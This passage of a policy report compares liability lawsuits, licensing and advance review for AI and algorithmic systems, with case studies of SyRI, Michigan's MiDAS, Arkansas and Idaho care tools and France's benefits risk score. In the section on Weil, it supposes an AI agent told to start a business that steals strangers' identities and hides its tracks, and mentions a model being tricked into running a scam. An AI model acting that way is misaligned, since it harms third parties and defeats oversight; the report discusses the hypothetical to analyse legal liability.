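Sarel also expected evidence to decay, because an AI system may have corrected its error by the time anyone sues. This has been less of a problem than he feared where a company stores conversations. Discovery is harder when the records never contained the crucial fact, as with the ages missing from the Workday data.

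He is wary of combining rules and lawsuits. A regulator may make less effort because lawsuits already seem to be preventing harm. If meeting the rule protects a company from lawsuits, the company will do only what the rule requires, even when more care would cost little. If breaking the rule is enough to make the company liable, it will comply even when compliance costs more than it is worth. Customers then pay higher prices, and small competitors may leave the market.

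These are good reasons to design a mixture of rules and lawsuits carefully, but Shavell's model already handles some of them with a low minimum standard that doesn't protect those who meet it from liability. Kolstad and colleagues noted that American courts of the time did not accept compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence. Sarel's worry applies most where rules displace lawsuits, as Medicare law did with most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

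### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants AI policy to rely mainly on lawsuits under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause however careful they were. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would add the development of the most advanced AI systems.

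Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, Weil expects OpenAI to escape liability if it runs all the standard tests and someone then tricks the model into operating a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

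He helped design a Rhode Island bill to close one such gap. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it steals strangers' identities and hides its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong had a human done it, and nobody downstream of the developer intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

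Weil's most distinctive claim, made in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that liability works without agreement on how dangerous AI is. Weil argues that a regulator has to judge the danger before writing a rule, and experts disagree sharply about it, while a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, republished the essay, but that doesn't mean it endorses the argument.

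The claim is true of courts but not of companies. Liability prevents harm only through a company's own forecast of what it will have to pay. If the firm in the example faces full strict liability but believes the precaution prevents $5,000 of harm when it prevents $15,000, it will skip the precaution, and the court will make it pay only after the harm has occurred. Shavell found the same thing when he assumed that the regulator knew something about the risk that injurers did not. Relying on liability moves the disagreement about risk from legislators to companies, and the developers most likely to press ahead are those who think the danger is small. Compulsory insurance might correct some of that if insurers understand the risk better than developers do.

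In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, because firms already fear losing customers and often have to meet safety regulations. Lawsuits then add legal costs, which raise prices, without adding much safety.

Weil accepts part of this objection where AI harms its own users, who can take their business elsewhere, but puts more weight on harm to third parties. Naibel Benavides, killed by a Tesla at the roadside, could not have protected herself by refusing to buy one. The objection fits chatbots badly even when the harm is to users, because no safety regulator approves chatbots before release and parents can't easily see what their children are reading.

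Weil's approach is harder to apply to very large disasters, because no company or insurer could pay the damages. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies have used, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, where an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each case needs to cover only a thousandth of the cost, so a company able to pay $10 billion per case could in principle be held liable for the full $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, it could be held liable for only $100 billion.

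Under Weil's proposal, a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen, though liability was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary. The proposal would also conflict with a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil concedes that if warnings turn out to be rare, the country may need to require approval in advance, as it does for drugs. He also concedes that nobody can sue over diffuse harms such as misinformation, and that officials fear damages less than companies do, which limits his proposal for police software.

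### Licences

In their 2024 article *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making high-risk systems unlawful until the developer proves that its system is accurate, fair and free of manipulation, and has a legitimate purpose.

Licensing does well on three of Shavell's conditions. It no longer matters whether the developer can pay or whether victims sue, because the system has to pass review before it can hurt anyone. The burden of proof also partly makes up for the regulator's lack of information, because the developer has that information and must produce it. Inadequate documents like Europol's would have been a reason to refuse a licence.

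Licences do worst on administrative cost, and Weil adds two objections. Somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and a developer with approval has little reason to keep improving. A licensing authority can address the second objection by granting short licences and checking developers again.

The first is more serious, because the people whom a refusal harms usually go unnoticed. In mammography, a demand for proof of benefit would have kept the older, unhelpful software out of hospitals. It would also have held back the newer software until the end of the Swedish trial, and some women outside the trial would have been diagnosed later as a result.

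### What the calculation leaves out

Kaminski objects to regulators' reluctance to ask whether anyone should use a technology at all. In another 2023 article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, she also argues that risk regulation works best on quantifiable harms, tends to present political choices as technical ones, and usually does nothing to compensate the injured.

Much of the same criticism applies to Shavell's framework, because it needs a figure for h, the size of the harm, and there is no obvious figure for being filmed and analysed at a school gate every morning.

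An economist would reply that lawmakers can set a price where the market has none, as Illinois did for biometric data by fixing the sum a company owes for each violation. Weil criticises negligence for nearly the same reason that Kaminski criticises risk regulation, which is that the law addresses how carefully people carry out an activity but not whether they should do it at all. Strict liability would make a company consider whether its product is worth the harm, but only for harm that has a price. For other harms, a legislature has to decide whether to allow the technology, as France did when it banned facial recognition from the Olympic cameras.

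In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Maarten Herbosch rejects a different choice, between innovation and safety or ethics. He compares the EU's AI Act with the American proposal to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and argues that both fail by their own standards. He would add a few cheap procedural duties to existing law, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability.

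In the worked example, if records raised the share of victims able to sue from 40% to 60%, the precaution would save the firm $9,000, so the firm would spend the $8,000 it costs. Society would gain $7,000, so the records would be worth keeping at any cost below that. But the firm writes the records, sometimes after the fact, as Europol did, and a company that expects to be sued will word them carefully. Even good records cannot make an insolvent firm pay, and they come too late for anyone the system has already killed.

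## What happened when benefit-fraud algorithms were reviewed before and after use?

A government that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud can afford to compensate them, so inability to pay is rarely the obstacle it can be with firms. It is less certain that the victims will sue, since most have little money and many don't know that software flagged them. Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Michigan and France have used software to find fraud or overpayments, under very different legal checks. Arkansas and Idaho used software for a related task, deciding how much help disabled people would get at home.

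### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), let Dutch public bodies pool their records to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, describes the system in detail. For example, a city and the tax administration would ask the social affairs minister to run a project on a neighbourhood. A separate agency collected their records, replaced the names with codes and compared the records with a risk model, which gave points for suspicious signs, and more points for rarer ones. If a total passed a threshold, the agency restored the name and sent the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether to issue a "risk report". The report could stay on a register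 for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

Dutch agencies were linking records well before January 2014, when the statute that gave SyRI a legal basis took effect. In 2005, a project called Waterproof used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare claimants in 65 municipalities. After the data protection regulator criticised the project, investigators set up a separate environment for linking records, called the "black box". Twenty-two local projects used SyRI or its precursors between 2008 and 2014.

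Parliament passed that statute unanimously in 2013 and left the list of usable data to a decree. In 2014 the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws and decrees, objected that the draft decree's list left out hardly any personal data. The data protection regulator also criticized the draft. The government went ahead with 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, housing, education and health insurance, and Parliament did not stop the decree.

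The Council of State had found a real fault, but its advice was not binding. Six years later the Hague court made almost the same objection, writing that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".

A coalition led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, had sued in March 2018. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief that warned of threats to human rights, especially for the poorest. Dutch judges may not test a statute against the Dutch constitution, but they may test it against treaties, which is the reverse of the French Constitutional Council's position. The court applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

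The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify linking records, and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although the claimants said its projects had produced nothing. But the state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it, so the judges could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. They also could not tell whether the human check on each file was enough to prevent bias. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, where more searching will turn up more irregularities. The court found a risk of discrimination but made no finding that SyRI had discriminated.

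The court also faulted the lack of an independent check before each project. Each participating body decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined data. The group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one data protection impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and none for the five projects it launched under the statute. The lawsuit brought after deployment therefore succeeded partly because the review before deployment had been inadequate.

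On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court ruled the two private individuals' claims inadmissible and decided the case in favour of the organisations, so nobody had to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. This made the suit possible despite the secrecy around SyRI, but as a result the case produced no count of mistaken risk reports. The claimants had not asked for damages.

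### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. No law required an outside body to examine it first. Unlike SyRI, which flagged people for investigators, MiDAS could determine on its own that a worker had committed fraud.

The system looked for conflicts between workers' and employers' reports. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that former claimants no longer checked. A worker who didn't answer within ten days, or whose answers the program classified as an admission, could receive a fraud finding that no employee had reviewed. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

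One of the main errors came from averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over all 13 weeks. If a worker earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging made it look as if she had earned $500 every week, including the eight for which she reported no wages. Anyone who read the rule with a seasonal worker in mind could have seen the problem without running a test.

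Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them had found 93% to be wrong. The 93% applies only to the cases reviewed by then, not to all 53,633. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of another set of 28,000 cases and overturned 47.5% of those reviewed.

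The finished review covered 62,784 cases, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The error rate with staff involvement was much lower but still very bad, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

A reversed fraud finding does not always mean the claimant was innocent. Cases based on averaged wages made up 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 report. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency was still wrong to accuse them without enough evidence. The review also covered only people MiDAS had accused, so it does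 not show how much fraud the system missed.

There were two kinds of lawsuits. In the first, filed in April 2015, the United Auto Workers union and several claimants asked a federal court to stop the automatic fraud findings. The agency ended them that August, and in a settlement in early 2017 it agreed to re-examine past cases. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, had also called for a full review after the 93% error rate came out. MiDAS has a known error rate, unlike the systems in the leading American civil-rights cases over AI, because the state reviewed its own files under pressure.

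The second kind of suit sought damages. The agency refunded about $21 million, but people whose wages it had seized had also missed rent payments or gone bankrupt. Section 1983, the federal civil-rights statute, does not allow damages against a state itself, so the plaintiffs relied on Michigan's constitution in a class action filed in September 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late and that its constitution did not allow damages. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the second argument by four votes to three in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that October. That is about $450 for each reversed finding, though the settlement covered only people from whom the state had taken money.

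The lawsuits ended one way of using MiDAS, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept the rest of the program. In response to a state audit, the agency (2023) wrote that during the pandemic MiDAS could still open a case that established an overpayment and a fraud penalty if the information conflicted.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help at home to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health scheme for people with low incomes. From 2016, nurses filled in a long questionnaire instead, and a program used the answers to sort each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and nobody could tell her why.

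Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The litigation revealed that the software had not coded cerebral palsy properly, an error that state officials and the software vendor had not noticed. It had produced the wrong result for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. But the judge barred the program in May 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. American agencies must normally publish a new rule and take comments before applying it, which is a modest form of advance review open to anyone. The judge enforced that duty two years after the state should have met it. Proper notice would not necessarily have exposed the coding error, which was in the vendor's version of the program, but it would have told people like Dobbs that a formula was about to replace the nurse's judgement.

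Idaho's tool set a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The ACLU sued in January 2012. The state called the formula a trade secret, as SAS did with Houston's teacher scores, but this time the judge ordered disclosure. The state then produced a spreadsheet. Its developers had based the formula on past records, after discarding about two-thirds of them because of obvious errors. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure. The class had about 4,000 members, and a 2017 settlement required the state to develop a new method.

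Of the cases here, Idaho's lawsuit came closest to the technical audit a careful regulator would have done before deployment. It took four years and required a disclosure order and expert witnesses.

### The French family-benefits score

France's family-benefits fund, the Cnaf, pays family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits. Since the early 2010s it has given households a monthly risk score and used the scores to choose which households its staff check. A high score does not stop anyone's benefits, but it can lead an investigator to ask for bank statements or visit the home. The system covers more than 32 million people and produces 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Low income, unemployment and receiving the minimum-income or disability benefit all raise the score.

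La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions of the score, calculated results for typical households, and published its analysis in November 2023. A month later, *Le Monde* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation that also found the score disadvantaged people in precarious circumstances. The journalists' work is the more independent of the two, because La Quadrature du Net campaigns against the score and is now suing over it. France's rights ombudsman sent the court an opinion in October 2025 that, according to the claimants, confirmed serious discrimination. The claimants also cite an internal study by the fund from that year as evidence.

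The score predicts overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes. People whose income changes every month and who fill in the most forms make the most mistakes, so an accurate model would flag them more often than a salaried couple with a steady income. This is a real defence of the score because it explains the gap, but it does not settle whether the gap is lawful. An accurate method can still be indirect discrimination if its burden on one group is out of proportion to its benefit. If the fund checked a random sample, it could learn how often each group is overpaid, whereas the results of targeted checks partly reflect where it chose to look. The fund's ethics committee has heard this argument, and minutes of a November 2025 working group, published by Cnaf (2025), record that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

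The working group also saw a risk that, if the score largely determines the outcome, a court would treat it as an automated decision even though a person takes part. The EU's Court of Justice took that view of credit scores in 2023.

Fifteen organisations brought the case to the Conseil d'État on 15 October 2024. They had no published decision introducing the score to challenge, so they asked the fund's director to withdraw it and, when he did not answer, challenged his silence as a refusal. Their application, posted online by the social workers' association ANAS, refers to a decision "revealed" by various documents and communications. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, including the CGT union and European Digital Rights. The coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and it expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. The suit seeks an end to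 the scoring but not damages for people the fund has checked.

The fund has meanwhile changed the system. On 15 January 2026 it released the source code of its current model, which it had previously refused to do. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the new model and the ethics committee and charter created in 2025. But the claimants had challenged a 2024 refusal, when the fund was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that older code on 28 January and had no answer when it filed its next observations. The claimants have tried to keep the case relevant by relying on the fund's internal study, which covers both versions.

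The ethics committee saw the new model before its launch, which is the closest the score has come to an advance check, though the committee is internal. One issue it considered came from a March 2025 reform, under which the fund pre-fills households' income declarations. A household that reports a figure at least €150 lower than the fund's in two declarations becomes 2.9 times as likely to be picked for a check, according to the October 2025 minutes (Cnaf, 2025). The minutes describe such corrections as rare and usually mistaken. But a household that is right also becomes more likely to be checked when it corrects the fund's error. The fund planned to run two models side by side until March 2027, one that takes account of the pre-filled forms and one that does not, and to blend their scores.

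It is still hard to say whether the score is worth its intrusion. Cnaf reported €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but the 2025 total comes from 29.2 million checks of every kind. The fund would need to compare the score with random selection to show what it adds.

### What the five cases can support

| System | Advance review | Warning before use | Time in use | People harmed | Compensation |
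|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Non-binding opinions on the draft rules | Almost any personal data would qualify | Six years under the statute; precursors earlier | Nobody has counted | None sought |
| MiDAS | None by an outside body | None known | 22 months of automatic findings | About 44,000 reversed findings | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement |
| Arkansas care hours | Public notice, which a judge found inadequate | None known | About two years | Hundreds through one coding error; more lost hours | Some people later sought damages |
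| Idaho care budgets | None known | None known | About five years | A class of about 4,000, not all with cuts | A new method; no general payout |
| French score | No published decision; an ethics committee from 2025 | None known | Since the early 2010s, with a new model in 2026 | Nobody has counted | None sought in the pending suit |

Michigan has a large number in the column on people harmed because the state reopened its files. Nobody has done the same for SyRI's risk reports or for French households that went through a check, so a blank in that column means the harm hasn't been counted. The table therefore can't show that the Dutch opinions, which the government ignored, were associated with the least harm.

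The programs also did different jobs. At first, a mistaken SyRI report could lead to nothing worse than an investigation, whereas a mistaken MiDAS finding led to a bill. MiDAS and the Arkansas program applied fixed rules, while Idaho's formula and the French score came from statistics on past cases. Reviewers could have found Michigan's averaging by reading the rules, but finding out whom the French score singles out required running it on households or having its data. Michigan depended on employers' quarterly reports, the Netherlands can link records through a single citizen number, and the French fund recalculates many benefits every quarter from what people declare. American claimants could also seek compensation, while the Dutch and French organisations asked judges to strike a system down.

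Two narrower conclusions are better supported. A non-binding opinion did not stop SyRI, although it identified a fault that a court later found decisive. None of the agencies running the four systems that courts or lawsuits curbed found the problem itself and stopped in time; outsiders had to force them to act. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an agency that tested its software, found problems and quietly dropped it would not appear in a list of court cases.

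Replacing SyRI in the table with the Dutch childcare-benefit case would also change the comparison, making the Netherlands look far worse than Michigan. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model, with nationality among its inputs, to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments, many for sums they could not afford. No court stopped the model. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the affair, the government resigned over it in January 2021, and the state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

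## How long does each route take, who can use it, and does it change behaviour?

The Dutch tax authority began using its childcare-benefit model in 2013, and the government resigned over the affair more than seven years later. Advance review has much tighter deadlines. France's Constitutional Council has one month to rule, and a prior consultation has a deadline of eight to 14 weeks. An American judge has no fixed deadline for deciding a lawsuit.

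The table lists those deadlines alongside dated cases. The newest is a lawsuit over the 2026 death of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT produced a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

| Case | Harm or first use | Review or suit began | Outcome | Time from start to outcome |
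|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic camera law, Constitutional Council | Not yet in use | April 2023 | Upheld, May 2023 | 30 days |
| Social-network ban, Constitutional Council | Not yet in force | July 2026 | Struck down, August 2026 | 22 days |
| Europol's message-sorting models, prior consultation | Still in development | January 2021 | Critical opinion, March 2021 | About two months |
| Nice school cameras, French regulator | Apparently in use | April 2023 (inspection) | Negative opinion, May 2025 | 25 months |
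| SyRI, Dutch suit | January 2014 | March 2018 | Struck down, February 2020 | 23 months |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 15 months |
| SafeRent tenants | 2021 | 2022 | Settlement approved, November 2024 | Over two years |
| Williams v. Detroit | January 2020 | April 2021 | Settlement, June 2024 | 38 months |
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict, August 2025; on appeal | About four years |
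| Michigan fraud findings, damages suit | From October 2013 | September 2015 | Settlement, October 2022 | Seven years |
| Mobley v. Workday | By June 2021 | February 2023 | Pending | 45 months so far |
| Wan family v. OpenAI | 2026 | October 2026 | Pending | Under six weeks so far |

The advance reviews look quick partly because the count starts when somebody submits a law or a plan. Nobody submitted the Nice scheme, so more than two years passed between the regulator's inspection and its opinion. The table also makes lawsuits look faster than they are, because the unfinished ones have no end date. Derek Mobley's case has already lasted longer than those of Garcia, Williams and the SafeRent tenants.

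Suits over AI do not seem unusually slow by American standards. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims and found that they ended an average of five years after the injury. Williams waited about four and a half years.

A lawsuit can stop a practice long before anyone is compensated. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings seven years before it settled with the people whose wages it had seized.

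### Who can start a review or a suit

In France, only politicians can send a law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. Someone who will walk past the cameras every day can write to the judges, but the judges are free to ignore the letter. The organisation that wants to use the system decides whether to request prior consultation, unless the regulator hears of the plan and orders the organisation to submit it. A member of the public can complain to the regulator but can't demand a consultation.

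Americans can sue without anyone's permission, but only if they have been injured or are about to be. An American association generally needs a member who could have sued alone. Associations can sue more easily in the Netherlands and France, where they have challenged SyRI and the family-benefits score without identifying a victim.

State attorneys general can sue without representing a particular victim, and they can share the work. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the eight who sued OpenAI in October filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Many of the claims resemble ones that states had settled with Meta in August. Private plaintiffs filed five complaints at about the same time. Most attorneys general are elected, so access to these suits depends on politicians' priorities,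 much as a referral does in France.

### How victims drop out of lawsuits

Medicine has a good estimate of how many victims never claim. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio and colleagues, 1991) used a review of patients' records from New York hospitals and found that eight of 280 patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI, because it would mean checking everyone a system had judged, including people who never suspected they had been harmed.

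The biggest reason people don't sue over a score or a match is probably that they don't know about it. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest was not added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, until 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes the same batch of entries, which includes an allegation that Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers.

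Those who do find out must then show what the system did. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) analyse federal court opinions in disputes involving AI. Excluding those about lawyers' and litigants' own use of AI, 136 of 342 opinions describe the technology only as "AI". They argue that plaintiffs prefer claims that don't require an explanation of how the system works. Face recognition is a good example, since 23 of the 25 opinions on biometric systems raised privacy issues. Plaintiffs seeking Illinois's fixed sums for biometric violations needn't prove that the software ever misidentified a face.

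Causation is easier to argue when a company's own software had flagged the danger, as the Raines say happened with their son's messages. Yu and Hutson cite a similar allegation against Uber. A passenger said the company's model had rated her ride a high risk for sexual assault, and that Uber neither warned her nor changed the driver.

A lawyer who works for a share of the award will not be interested in a small loss. A third of a $3,000 loss is $1,000, which would not pay for an expert witness. If 10,000 people each lost $3,000, a third is $10 million, which is why class actions matter so much here. Yu and Hutson found 37 opinions with class-action plaintiffs, and 25 of those relied on consumer-protection statutes. But a judge has to agree that the claims belong together, and Workday is contesting that they do.

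Many users have also accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character Technologies had invoked such a clause and a $100 cap on its liability against her family, based on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The Section 230 shield for online services also ends some cases early. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court applied it to Facebook's recommendations of material linked to terrorists, so no court decided whether the recommendations had contributed to an attack.

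The last group settles. Duffy reported for CNN that Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case along with four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. These were individual suits, so other families have no fund to claim from, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

If half the remaining victims dropped out at each of these five stages, about three in a hundred would reach a judgment. The real proportions surely vary a lot. A family with a dead child and a complete chat log is likely to get through the early stages, while a rejected job applicant will usually go no further than the first.

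### How systems drop out of advance review

The Constitutional Council never reviews most AI systems because they can be used without a new law. A company can launch a chatbot in France without one, and the family-benefits fund scored households for years without even publishing a decision.

Where there is a law, somebody has to refer it to the Council for review. Parliament passes several dozen laws a year, and the Council reviews about twenty. Referral depends on opposition, so a law that every party supports is the least likely to be reviewed. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI statute unanimously. Under the French rules, there might well not have been 60 deputies willing to challenge a law like that.

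A referred law can still contain an article that nobody contests, which may have happened to the 2026 extension of the camera trial.

Prior consultation loses systems earlier, since the organisation itself decides whether the regulator sees its plan.

Secrecy defeats both routes. If an employer secretly scores applicants and writes no assessment, the regulator has nothing to review and the applicants don't know there is anything to sue over, so a lawsuit can't catch what the review missed. Lawsuits are a better backstop for visible harms such as a car crash, where the victim's family will know that something went wrong even if no official ever inspected the car.

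### Counting lawsuits and incidents

No public body keeps a full list of AI lawsuits, and the unofficial lists count different things. Yu and Hutson count written opinions, so one long case can appear several times and a case that settles early may not appear. The consultancy J.S. Held counts new filings. Its figures come from Ocean Tomo, part of the firm, and from its own *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026). Cornerstone Research counts shareholder suits, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *AI-Related Lawsuits Drive Sharp Rise In Securities Class Action Filings*.

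Lists of AI incidents depend on news reports. Editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the database's totals. The OECD uses software to collect reports in several languages.

| Who counts | What | Figures | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Hutson | US federal opinions | 559 from 2006 to April 2026, 217 of them about AI used in court proceedings | State courts; suits with no opinion; opinions that say "algorithm" instead of AI |
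| J.S. Held | New AI lawsuits | 62 in 2024; 84 in 2025; 42 in April to June 2026 | Disputes that never reach a court |
| Risk & Insurance, from Cornerstone Research | AI-related shareholder class actions | 16 in 2025; 15 in the first half of 2026 | Everyone except investors |
| Stanford HAI, from the AI Incident Database | Reported incidents | 233 in 2024; 362 in 2025 | Harms with little press coverage, especially outside English |
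| OECD | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 17,000 by September 2026 | Harms no journalist reported |

All these figures are rising, but estimates of the rate differ. J.S. Held's total for 2025 was 35% above the year before. Jergler, writing for Claims Journal, cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that puts the rise in the same year at 137%, and the rise since 2021 at 978%. Gallagher's data come from Testudo, a company that underwrites AI risks and so has something to gain from alarming numbers. For current cases, a better source may be *DAIL*, a list run by the GW Ethical Tech Initiative at George Washington University's law school. Its founder told GW Today that waiting for a published decision can leave a reader a year or two behind, so the list records suits from the first complaint. It leaves out patent cases.

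Dividing lawsuits by incidents would not give a meaningful catch rate, because the two lists barely overlap. Intellectual property is the largest group of opinions, with 135 of the 342, but accounts for almost no incidents. Only 38 opinions concern injuries and similar harmful conduct, and 22 (6%) concern discrimination. Discrimination and unequal performance make up about 15% of the incidents that Yu and Hutson compared. They partly blame the gap on rules that require proof of intent, but disparate-impact claims don't require it, so ignorance and cost probably explain more of the gap.

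The incident list also contains many harms that neither route could have caught. Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, Atherton classes 27 as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations, together about a third. Scammers don't file impact assessments, and their victims usually can't find them to sue. The proportion is only a rough guide, because Atherton warns that the groupings reflect what the editors chose to research, and he spent part of the period looking for older cases in Kosovo.

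A rise in reports does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though this may only be because other AI news has grown faster.

### Product changes after lawsuits

Companies and police forces do change their practices after lawsuits, as OpenAI and the Detroit police did, but it is hard to say what would have happened without the suits.

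Character Technologies' ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced on 29 October 2025, is hard to attribute to lawsuits alone. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) mentions regulatory pressure alongside the suits. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two senators introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors the day before the announcement. Fortune (2026) says the ban may also protect the company from further claims, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. Whether the ban protects children depends on the age checks, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about them.

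The changes also tend to address only the kind of harm in the complaint. OpenAI's parental controls were a response to a case about a suicidal teenager. They would not help an adult who asks how to come off a medicine, which is roughly the situation in the Wan family's suit. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that tapering off the medicine contributed to their daughter's death.

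The evidence on advance review is even thinner. Google and Meta gave way to the Irish regulator, but French supermarkets have not given way to theirs.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers could reward careful AI companies with lower premiums, but so far the industry has mostly worked on excluding AI from cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published a set of generative-AI exclusions in July 2025. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

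Insurers must file such forms with state regulators. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. The records are not policies, and an insurer that files in forty states may produce forty of them. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley among the companies that had filed by April. However, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI. A vice president at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

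An exclusion applies however careful the customer is, so a contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a claim that follows from it, even if he checked the figures thoroughly. This might give a rich company more reason to take care, because it would have to pay the whole loss itself, but a small company may be unable to pay. The wording refers to systems that create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That fits a chatbot better than a face recognition program, and insurers and customers will probably end up in court over cases in between.

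A few insurers attach conditions instead. The start-up AIUC audits AI systems, and its founder told Fortune (2025) that those that pass could get better terms, as cars with airbags do. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company insured based on this audit, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Even if the agents had passed every test, the results would exclude only failure rates above about 6 in 10,000, by the rule of three. A lower rate could still mean many failures, because ElevenLabs runs over three million agents. The audit is still useful because its tests concentrate on situations where trouble is likely.

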